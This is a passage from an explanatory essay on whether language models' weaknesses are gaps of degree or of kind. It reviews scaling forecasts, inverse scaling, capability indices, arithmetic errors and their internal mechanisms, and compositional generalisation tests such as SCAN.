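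That margin is wider than it sounds. By the scaling formula Gwern used, cutting the error from 1.9 to 1.8 takes about three times as much computing power. This is only a rough guide because the formula describes a different family of models, and most of the predictions were off by less than 0.1. Snell and colleagues also measured how early they could predict successfully. For the exam questions, they could do so using models that had used 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to start improving on the task. The figure was 3.9 for school maths, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. They pointed out that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's performance across a thousandfold increase in computing power, but on an ability that had already started to improve.

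They also predicted that LLaMA 2 models would start to improve sharply on a set of difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. Nobody has checked the forecast, because Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model large enough to test it.

If fine-tuning raises a small model's score above the floor, its design allows it to do at least part of the task, which is evidence against a difference of kind. That evidence is weaker if the model may have learned some quirk of the test, and Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the take-off point. If fine-tuning doesn't help at any size, that favours a difference of kind. When even fine-tuning is impractical, researchers can look for an easier task that tends to improve along with the hard one. The survey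 *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work along these lines that found sudden abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

### Scores that fall

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), offered prizes of up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Contestants submitted sets of questions along with the scores of GPT-3 models of different sizes. In one winning task, someone takes a good bet and loses, or takes a bad one and wins, and the model has to say whether the decision was right. Larger models were more likely to judge the decision by its outcome.

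*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported results on 11 of the tasks from models that took up to five times as much computing power to train. Scores on six of them fell and then recovered, and only four continued to get worse. A forecaster who extended the earlier curves would not have predicted the recoveries. Adding one worked example to the prompt flattened or reversed the four remaining declines. GPT-4 later reversed the decline on the betting task.

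This probably happens because the tasks contain a tempting wrong method. A small model guesses, a medium-sized one learns the wrong method and scores below chance, and a large one can work out what the question asks. If so, the decline was itself a sign of learning. Even after the recovery, the largest model did no better than the smallest on many of the six tasks, and often even the best model was close to chance. *Inverse Scaling* also reports a task where scores rose before they fell, so a short run of improvement can mislead too.

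### Scores that stay flat

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, argues that scaling stopped helping two older model families, Pythia and Meta's OPT, with certain tasks. Between the smallest OPT model (125 million parameters) and the largest tested (30 billion), average prediction error on a set of multiple-choice maths questions from MMLU fell by 31%, but accuracy stayed between 19% and 20%. Accuracy on arithmetic problems, however, rose from 2.4% to 31%.

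This is a good reason not to forecast an ability from prediction error alone, but it is weak evidence of a ceiling. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the models did no better than chance. A model of any size that always picked the same letter would score 20% if that letter was right for a fifth of the 250 questions. Marín doesn't report which letters the models chose, though he suspects a systematic bias. In another experiment in the paper, two of the OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU before he altered them. All the MMLU scores in that experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so it may have used as few as 16 questions, but the two scores still seem inconsistent with a ceiling of 20%.

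Other models of the same general design provide better evidence. The OpenLLaMA models that Snell and colleagues used also predict one token after another, and they rose above guessing on MMLU as a whole by 13 billion parameters. Du and colleagues likewise found that models rose above guessing on MMLU once their prediction error was low enough. So the basic design probably isn't what held back OPT and Pythia. Marín, who ran the experiments in January 2024, wrote that he didn't know whether the pattern extended to other models or reflected anything fundamental.

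To support a claim of a ceiling, a plateau should sit clearly above guessing and below the highest possible score. It should also persist after fine-tuning and across several model families. The flat line in Marín's study is not clearly between guessing and the highest possible score, and the evidence from OpenLLaMA suggests that it does not persist across model families.

### Replacing computing power with general capability

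Computing power is often inconvenient to use as the horizontal axis, because companies rarely publish it and two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in ability. Researchers can instead use a general capability index, a single score for each model estimated from many benchmarks. The plot then shows whether the lagging ability improves as general capability rises.

Such indices rely on item response theory, a branch of statistics from educational testing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines it as a set of techniques for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from the record of who got what right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks, using the formula

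score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how sharply scores rise. If capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. A computer adjusts all the numbers at once until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap to connect them.

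The table uses their capability estimates for three OpenAI models and applies the formula to two invented benchmarks with difficulties of 2 and 3.5. Both have an α of 3.

| Model | Estimated capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 23% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 57% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 88% | 7% |

The models seem stuck near zero on the harder benchmark, but under the formula these scores are the lower end of an ordinary S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units of capability a year. At that rate, a model would reach 50% on the harder benchmark about a year and a half after GPT-5.

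Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On average, it explained 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Epoch AI, the research group where several of them work, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Models with similar index scores can perform very differently on a hard test. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8 with a score of 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, and GPT-5 mini at 142.0 with 19%.

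Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, connected this approach to computing power. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and looked for the weighted averages that captured most of the differences. A single average captured nearly 80% and three captured about 97%. The most important one rose with almost every benchmark, while the others reflected reasoning and programming. Within each family, the main average followed a straight line:

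capability = θ × log(computing power) + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between model families because some training recipes get more ability out of the same computing power. Scores on harder tasks follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how larger models would do on several tasks that had seemed to show sudden jumps, using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps.

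If an index predicts the lagging ability this well, the gap behaves like a difference of degree. But the index rises with better methods as well as with scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year if computing power stayed fixed, more than half of the 0.55 total, although the plausible range ran from 0.1 to 0.5. When they extended the trend from September 2024, the forecast was too low for the following year's models, probably because models that reason before answering had arrived. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was of this type. A good fit to the index therefore suggests that the gap will close if general progress continues, which is usually what matters more for a forecast, but it doesn't show that scaling alone would close it.

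### Reading what the index leaves over

To test a lagging ability, researchers should leave its benchmark out of the index, so the score doesn't help predict itself. They can then compare each model's actual score with the score predicted from the index. If the same models keep falling short, the ability depends on something besides general capability.

This needn't make the ability unreachable. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on a test of fixing real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test involving images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Google and Claude's maker, Anthropic, were both building large language models, so these differences from the predictions probably reflect what each company chose to train for. Anthropic could presumably reduce them for Claude by changing its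 priorities.

Looking at what the formula leaves unexplained won't reveal a weakness that all the models share, because the formula gives a high difficulty to any benchmark on which every model does badly. It also assumes that a sufficiently capable model will score 100% on any benchmark, so it can't detect a ceiling. Anyone who suspects a difference of kind can instead plot the lagging score directly against the index and see whether it climbs. Ho and colleagues warned that the formula probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which nearly every model scores close to zero. Forecasts would then predict progress on those benchmarks later than it actually happens.

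The spacing of the scale is also partly conventional. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that an index of this kind resembles IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 needn't be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A different statistical model could stretch one part of the scale and turn a sudden jump into a gentle slope. But this stretching wouldn't change the order of the AI models, so it is safer to check whether those with a higher index do better on the lagging test than to draw strong conclusions from the shape of the curve.

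Even that check can give too favourable a result. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. But it cautions that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. So the fairest comparison is between models released at about the same time.

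Researchers don't agree on how many separate factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions one study that found a single factor and another that found three, and attributes such conflicts to the choice of models and tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), general capability accounted for about half the variation in scores. Only one other factor stood out from random noise, and just barely. It separated Claude models from the rest and was associated with strength at long computer tasks and weakness in vision and advanced maths.

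That article offers two explanations for why one number predicts so much. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but an ability that developers neglect would improve only in the deep one. The article leans slightly towards the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced maths.

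The article proposes testing this with an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked into training data, to see whether scores still follow general capability. Such a test is hard to arrange, because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, and the benchmarks that attract attention tend to be ones the top models do badly on. If newer models improved on such a benchmark without special training, that would favour the deep explanation and make a gap on it look like one of degree.

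## Arithmetic: reading the errors and the mechanism

Arithmetic largely avoids the problem of not knowing what a model saw in training. There are about 8 × 10^19 ways to pair up ten-digit numbers, so a randomly chosen pair will almost never repeat a sum from the training data. Testers can also raise the difficulty one digit at a time. And because we know every step of the schoolbook method, we can often work out how a model reached a wrong answer.

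### GPT-3's sums

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which describes tests on ten kinds of arithmetic problem. Each kind had 2,000 random problems, scored by exact match. The table gives the largest model's accuracy figures for addition and subtraction, which *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reprints.

| Digits in each number | Addition, no examples in the prompt | Addition, with solved examples | Subtraction, with solved examples |
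|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 80.4% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 0.65% | 9.3% | 9.9% |

With solved examples, GPT-3 also got 29% of two-digit multiplications right. A version with 13 billion parameters got about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right, and under 10% on every other type of problem. Making the model 13 times as large therefore raised the score on three-digit addition from under 10% to 80%, which looks like a difference of degree.

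OpenAI checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The wrong answers often left out a carried 1, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model was calculating. But a model that had memorised single-digit sums and added each column separately would make the same mistake. Such a model would get only about 30% of three-digit additions right, though, because in the rest the units or tens column adds up to ten or more. GPT-3 got 80% right, so it must have been carrying most of the time.

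The fall in accuracy at four and five digits is harder to explain. If GPT-3 had made independent errors at a constant rate per digit, its 80% on three-digit sums would imply about 70% on five-digit sums, but it scored 9%. Each digit must have been harder to get right in longer numbers. One likely reason is that GPT-3's fixed vocabulary cut long numbers into tokens in unpredictable places, according to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey. The survey also reports that accuracy depends heavily on how often the numbers appear in text, and that GPT-3 could add familiar large numbers, such as 12345678 and 87654321.

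A later experiment supports the explanation about tokens. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a GPT-2 model, less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, that learned to split numbers into digits before calculating. It did very well on the four- and five-digit additions and subtractions that GPT-3 had mostly failed. The smaller model had extra training on arithmetic, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the result shows that GPT-3 didn't need to be larger to add five-digit numbers. Multiplication was still difficult even with the digits separated.

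### A cliff at the edge of the training data

The best-known argument that transformers don't really learn to multiply comes from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The paper represents each calculation as a graph, in which every intermediate result is a point and arrows connect it to the results it depends on. To work out 7 × 49, for example, you multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6. Then you multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, add the 6 to get 34, and put the 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. Longer numbers give deeper graphs, with more steps in a row, and wider ones, with more results to keep track of.

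GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, but only 4% of those with four-digit numbers, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications, covering nearly every problem up to a certain size (such as three digits by three, or four by two). It became almost perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every step produced the same pattern. They also kept training long after its score stopped improving, in case it would suddenly generalise, as networks do in grokking. They spent $50,000 on one such run and $40,000 on another, but the model did not improve on larger problems.

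They concluded that transformers solve such problems by matching pieces of calculations they have seen before. The pieces of a calculation had appeared more often in the training data when the model got the answer right than when it got it wrong. More tellingly, on one problem size that the model had not trained on, 82% of its correct answers followed written working that contained a mistake, so those answers can't have come from the working alone.

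The cliff is strong evidence that this model had not learned a general procedure, because someone who can multiply three-digit numbers by the schoolbook method can also multiply five-digit ones, though more slowly and with more mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about transformers in general. Dziri and colleagues trained one base model with one recipe and didn't vary its size. They also acknowledged that transformers can in theory represent solutions to all the tasks in the study. The link with the training data could also appear in a model that had learned the method, since calculations made of common pieces, such as those with many zeros, are easier even for someone who knows it.

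The earlier paper *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) found the same sharp drop in accuracy in addition. One model trained on numbers of up to five digits got nearly 100% right at those lengths and 0% on longer numbers, with or without written steps. But models that learned from a "tutor", which demonstrated each elementary action, got 100% at every length tested, up to 30 digits. The gap was one of kind for the ordinary training method, but a different way of teaching closed it.

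### How far the edge has moved

In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit multiplication. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits.

sanand0 (2025), in *LLM Mental Math*, tried seven products of increasing size on dozens of models. In May 2025 the average accuracy was 96% for 12 × 12, 66% for two four-digit numbers, 24% for two six-digit numbers and 0% for two nine-digit numbers, according to *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, a post about the same test. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right on all five attempts.

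This was an informal check, and it probably exaggerates the improvement on the longest product. The original test used JavaScript, which rounded the expected answer, so it may have marked correct answers wrong. Every model was also given the same, easily recognised numbers. A model could well have seen the longest product, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, before. Random numbers would have been a better test.

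Those models could write out their working, but others have improved without doing so. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave Qwen3.5-397B ten solved examples and made it answer immediately. It got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right. This result rules out any claim that transformers can't multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps, though we can't tell how much of it came from scale, since Qwen's training may well have included a lot of arithmetic.

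Accuracy still falls as the calculation grows. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measures the size of a calculation by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of nonzero digits, so two five-digit numbers without zeros score 10 × 10 = 100. Accuracy was often close to zero for scores above 100.

Patil and colleagues make a stronger claim about limits. They told seven models, from Llama 3 8B to Qwen3 235B, to work step by step, and none could multiply 15-digit numbers, even though answers within 0.5% counted as right. A model needs only the first few digits and the right length to get that close, so the models probably made a cruder error than missing a carry. Accuracy also collapsed for all seven when they had to add up between 20 and 30 single-digit products, such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3. Because size made no difference, Patil and colleagues called this "a hard architectural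 constraint".

But a model that writes out its steps can keep a running total, so it never has to hold 30 results at once. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1, a transformer, completed far more than 30 such steps. So the seven models did not fail because of a limit on all transformers. They may have needed different training, or the test may have held them all back, for example by cutting off long answers.

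### What the mistakes reveal

If a model has a working procedure but carries it out unreliably, its mistakes should occur mostly at the hardest steps, and its accuracy should decline gradually as problems require more of those steps. A model without a general procedure should do well up to the largest problem size it trained on and then fail almost completely, as GPT-3 did in Dziri and colleagues' experiments.

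Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, looked for such patterns in addition. They asked leading models for the sum of two random numbers of the same length, from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length and an instruction to write just the answer. Even at 20 digits, most models made a noticeable number of mistakes. (The instruction doesn't necessarily stop a reasoning model from working privately before it replies, so these results don't belong cleanly to models that answer at once.)

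Most of the mistakes were of two types. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. If the first number in 555,555 + 123,456 shifts one place to the left, for example, the answer becomes 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to only 9, as in 10 + 19 = 39, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10. These two types made up 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's.

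Misalignment seems to depend partly on how the tokeniser splits numbers. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokens hold three digits each, counting from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end. This weakness has little to do with reasoning, and a developer could perhaps reduce it by changing the tokeniser.

Close carry errors look more like random slips. If they are, accuracy should follow the formula for repeated independent steps, with each close carry as one step. To test this, Bie and colleagues selected sums, typically about 75 digits long, with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many carries each model got right before its first mistake. The counts were often close to what independent slips would produce. Under this formula, a model with a 2% error rate per close carry would get 74% of these sums right, and one with a 1%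 error rate would get 86%.

That pattern fits a working procedure with noise in it, which favours a difference of degree. Bie and colleagues still thought scaling alone was unlikely to solve the problem, because every model they tested made many mistakes on long numbers. Larger models generally did better, but the study compared finished products without holding the method fixed, so its results can't show whether further scaling would stop helping.

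Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation for the noise. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. Like other language models, it writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to determine the carry before it has worked out the columns to the right. They suggest that it estimates a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

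If the estimate contains random noise with standard deviation σ, errors should happen mainly when the potential is close to a whole number:

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the fractional part of the potential and Q(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by more than x standard deviations. The best fit was a σ of about 0.05. With that much noise, a potential of 1.98 leads to an error about a third of the time, 1.90 about 2% of the time and 1.51 practically never. The model's real error rate rose and fell in much the same way.

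Wen and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the column total and the carry potential from the network's internal state. Using these readings to correct inconsistent digits raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a related test, combining the probe's column total with the true carry gave 96.0%, while combining the true column total with an estimated carry gave 90.5%. So the column total was usually right, and the carry was less reliable. They could also make the model write a digit one higher by pushing its internal state towards a higher carry, which is better evidence than a correlation that this state affects the answer.

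This mechanism can improve steadily without ever becoming exact. The hundreds column receives a carry in 2,499 + 1,501 but not in 2,499 + 1,500, although the carry potentials are 1.00 and 0.99. A model with a σ of 0.05 could hardly distinguish the two. Each extra 9 in such a run requires ten times less noise, but also makes the run about ten times rarer. A bigger model could therefore make these errors arbitrarily rare if its noise keeps falling, but eliminating them would require another method, such as working from the units upwards and recording each carry.

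The explanation doesn't extend to multiplication, at least in small models. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplications to five models with roughly one to three billion parameters. For two-digit numbers, the noise formula predicted Qwen3.5-2B's errors less accurately than a flat line would have. This isn't very surprising, since multiplying two-digit numbers mixes several partial products together and the carry potential can reach 17.

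Bolton and colleagues instead found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit matched the right one in parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with 44% for random errors. This may be because parity is easy to work out. It depends only on the units digits of the two numbers being multiplied and on whether their tens digits are even, so a model could learn it without learning to find the digit itself. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so it may reflect how Qwen models are trained. In the highest columns, most of the errors were again off by one.

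This looks more like several partial methods of varying effectiveness than like noise in the schoolbook method. Size also did not help in the one size comparison the study allows. The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 61% overall, and the 2-billion-parameter version scored 56%.

### Inside the networks

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares small two-layer transformers trained in different ways, to find out why training so often fails to produce a multiplication procedure. Each had to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. One learned in the standard way, from 80,800 questions and answers, and got less than 1% right. Another started with examples that included all the intermediate steps. At each stage of training, the researchers deleted a few more tokens from the start of those steps, until only the question and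 answer remained. This transformer got 100% right.

The two networks had the same architecture, so the architecture can't have been the obstacle. Enlarging the standard network to 12 layers didn't help.

The networks wrote the answer from right to left, starting with the units digit. To get each digit, a network has to multiply the pairs of digits that contribute to that place, add the products and add the carry. In 12 × 34, the units place gets 2 × 4 = 8. The tens place gets 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the network should write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds place gets 1 × 3 plus the carry, which makes 4, and the answer is 408. The middle digits of a long product are the hardest because they need the most pairs and a carry that depends on all the places to the right.

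Under standard training, the network learned the digits at both ends but never the middle ones. It got about 81% of digits right. If the errors had been independent, about 19% of the eight-digit answers would have been entirely correct, but only about 1% were, so partial credit is misleading here.

In the successful network, the first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer retrieved the relevant ones. Bai and colleagues then used standard training but also trained the network to predict the running total for each place, and accuracy rose to 99%.

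For small transformers under standard training, this comes close to a difference of kind, because a larger network failed in the same way and a different method succeeded. But 12 layers is still small. Bai and colleagues cite a study in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% after fine-tuning, and Qwen3.5-397B's 90.6% also suggests that larger models can succeed. We don't know whether these models succeeded because of their size or because their training data contained worked examples.

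*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model with about 10.6 million parameters that wrote out its multiplication steps. It got the single-digit products right and appended the correct number of zeros, but scored 0% on whole answers. It failed at the last line, where it had to sum as many as nine numbers at once. The paper attributes this to the network's limited depth. That may be wrong, since the successful network of Bai and colleagues combined 16 products with only two layers. An easy test would be to have the model add the numbers two at a time, since it could already add two numbers almost perfectly.

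Researchers have also studied how ordinary language models, without special training in arithmetic, get their answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Nikankin and colleagues described a "bag of heuristics", in which several flawed mechanisms each make the right answer somewhat more probable. According to Bolton and colleagues' summary, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a more geometric method, in which models place numbers on a helix, a kind of spiral, and add two numbers by combining their positions. This resembles the small network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, which added by rotating around a circle. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a probe based on a circular pattern could read the first digit of a model's answer from its internal state, while a probe based on a straight line could not.

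These descriptions are compatible. Suppose one mechanism estimates that 37 + 48 is in the eighties, and another works out that it ends in 5. Neither computes the whole sum, but together they give 85. The helix can represent both, because the distance along it gives a number's size and the position around it gives the last digit. With longer numbers, the first mechanism gives only the first few digits and the second only the last few, which would explain why the middle digits are so often wrong. Dziri and colleagues likewise found that their models learned to get the first and last digits of a product from the first and last digits of the numbers multiplied.

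Models also seem to treat digits separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate pathways for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a number such as 147 as a single token. These pathways could be the start of a general procedure if the model applies the same rule in each. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) suggests that Gemma-2-2b did not, since it had no single method for adding numbers of different lengths.

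Extrapolating from short numbers to long ones is risky, because a model that is perfect at three digits may be using a method that doesn't work at ten. This evidence doesn't prove that such models have a ceiling, since a collection of shortcuts can cover more cases as a model grows.

### Three kinds of system

For models that answer immediately, the evidence favours a difference of degree on numbers of any fixed, moderate length. GPT-3 improved greatly with size on three-digit addition, and large models now usually get four-digit multiplication right, which was once a standard example of failure. No theorem rules out longer numbers, since a single forward pass can in theory do both addition and multiplication. But nobody has shown that ordinary training ever finds a method that works at every length, and experiments with small networks suggest that it tends to find a less general one. It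 is reasonable to expect the limit to keep rising by a digit or two at a time, but not to disappear.

When models write out their working, the gap now also looks like one of degree, although a change of method made it so. The remaining gap depends mostly on how reliably they carry out each step. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² single-digit products, which is 81 for nine digits and 10,000 for a hundred. If a model made one uncorrected mistake in every 10,000 products, it would get about 99% of nine-digit multiplications right but only 37% of hundred-digit ones. Making fewer mistakes, or catching some of them, would extend the range. The sharp drops in accuracy found in 2022 and 2023 are a reason for caution, because those models also wrote out their steps and still failed on numbers longer than those they had trained on. A tester should therefore include numbers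 far longer than any the developer is likely to have used in training, and see whether accuracy falls gradually or collapses.

For models with tools, the gap had nearly closed by early 2026. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short program when it could run code, and it was the only system whose accuracy stayed close to 100% on long sums. It still made occasional mistakes because it didn't use the tool or miscopied the tool's answer.

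## Compositionality: testing new combinations

Long multiplication is one case of compositionality, the ability to understand or build new wholes from known parts and rules. The same ability lets anyone who knows the words "purple", "giraffe" and "bicycle" picture a purple giraffe riding a bicycle, though they have probably never seen one. Researchers were arguing about whether neural networks can do this long before large language models existed.

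### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that some human abilities always occur together. For example, everyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". They called this systematicity and argued that a theory of the mind has to explain it.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) explains why this was a problem for neural networks. A symbolic system might store "John saw Mary" as SAW(John, Mary). That requires a symbol for each person and one for seeing, so the system already has everything it needs to store SAW(Mary, John). A neural network stores the sentence as a pattern of activity across many units. Nothing requires that pattern to have separate parts for John, Mary and seeing, so a network could in principle learn one sentence without the other.

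This left supporters of neural networks with a dilemma. If a network has no such pieces, its systematicity is unexplained. If it has them, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the network is only a way of building a symbolic system, and that the symbols explain its behaviour.

They accepted that a network could behave systematically, so their argument is about mechanism and doesn't imply a limit on performance. But it suggests checking whether a network's successes are patchy in ways that a person's are not, because success on one combination may not guarantee success on similar ones.

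### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network has to translate into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. They used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading design for machine translation. The table gives the best average score on each test.

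| Commands kept out of training | Score on those commands |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Every command that takes 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
| Every longer command containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every longer command containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the training data included the held-out command only by itself. But turning left is also part of "walk left" and many other commands, so training included sequences that contained that action, but none that combined jumping with other actions.

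Even the successes were patchy. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". It's hard to imagine a person who understands the first command but not the second.

When Lake and Baroni added 8 longer "jump" commands to the training set, the network got 38% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88%. This looks like a difference of degree, although they suspected that people would need no such examples. The comparison with people may be unfair, because, as Lake and Baroni acknowledged, the network might have had no evidence that "jump" was the same kind of word as "walk", whereas an English speaker already knows that both are verbs. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) likewise argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation.

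Researchers then tried fairer tests and new designs. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested networks on new arrangements, such as "jump around right", of words they had already seen in combinations. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks did considerably better on these tests, but the researchers still concluded that they hadn't learned the rules. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a design that did much better on the original "jump" test. That improvement came from a change of method, so it doesn't show what scaling could have done.

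### A network that matched people

Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They used a small, standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters but changed how they trained it. The model worked through 100,000 short tasks, each with its own invented language, instead of learning a single language. In each task, it had to work out the rules from a few examples and apply them to new phrases.

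In one such language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Putting "fep" after a word shows its circle three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. The word "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. Someone who has learned this much should know that "dax fep kiki lug" is blue, red, red, red.

Lake and Baroni gave 14 examples from a language of this type to 25 people and asked them to interpret ten new phrases. People got 80.7% right, and the network got 82.4%. On phrases with longer answers than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network scored 77.8%.

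The close match between these scores is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni trained the network on human-like mistakes, at about the rate people made them. The best version got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer, which is more telling. The same training also nearly solved the "jump" test in SCAN, reducing the error rate from 99.27% for an ordinarily trained transformer to 0.22%.

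These results refute the claim that a standard network can't behave systematically on such tasks. They don't show that scaling would have been enough, since the improvement came from a different training method. That method also failed completely on SCAN's longer commands, and Lake and Baroni acknowledged that it works only when a new task resembles the training tasks.

### How systematic was it?

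Two later studies suggest that even this description was too generous. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the best of the published networks on 100 random phrases, using every possible pairing of words with colours. It got 51 of the phrases right under every pairing, 24 right under only some pairings and 25 wrong under every pairing. Accuracy on one phrase ranged from 16% to 62% depending on which colour the network had seen only by itself, though the choice of colour should make no difference.

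The network could also learn a word for "repeat 2 times", or for any other number up to 8, but not for "repeat once" or "repeat 9 times". Both numbers were outside its training range, which might excuse those failures. But when Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any words for "repeat 4 times", those networks couldn't reliably learn one either, although they had practised with 3 and 5. A person who understood repetition would not have this gap.

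Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, found the clearest failure. They retrained the network and gave it examples of two rules, one that reversed the order of its parts and one that kept it. Then they tested it on phrases that applied the two rules alternately, three times in all. They also tested the inner part of each phrase separately, and the outer part with the correct inner answer filled in. For one arrangement of the rules, the network got both parts right 98.8% of the time but the whole phrase right 0% of the time. For the other, the figures were 100% and 2.6%.

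Ordinary mistakes can't explain this, because the network would have got nearly every whole phrase right if it had carried out the two parts one after the other. Instead, it usually answered as if the phrase used the reversing rule three times, which suggests that it used a more familiar pattern.

When Willkomm and colleagues made the network four times as wide, its score on the standard test rose from 22.1% to 93.4%, but doubling the width again added only 2.1 percentage points. This could be a ceiling, but they measured it on the standard test, so the result doesn't show whether a much larger network could alternate the two rules. Nobody has tested people on these phrases either. Some people might also lose track, though they could presumably keep track with pencil and paper.

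### Whether scale is enough

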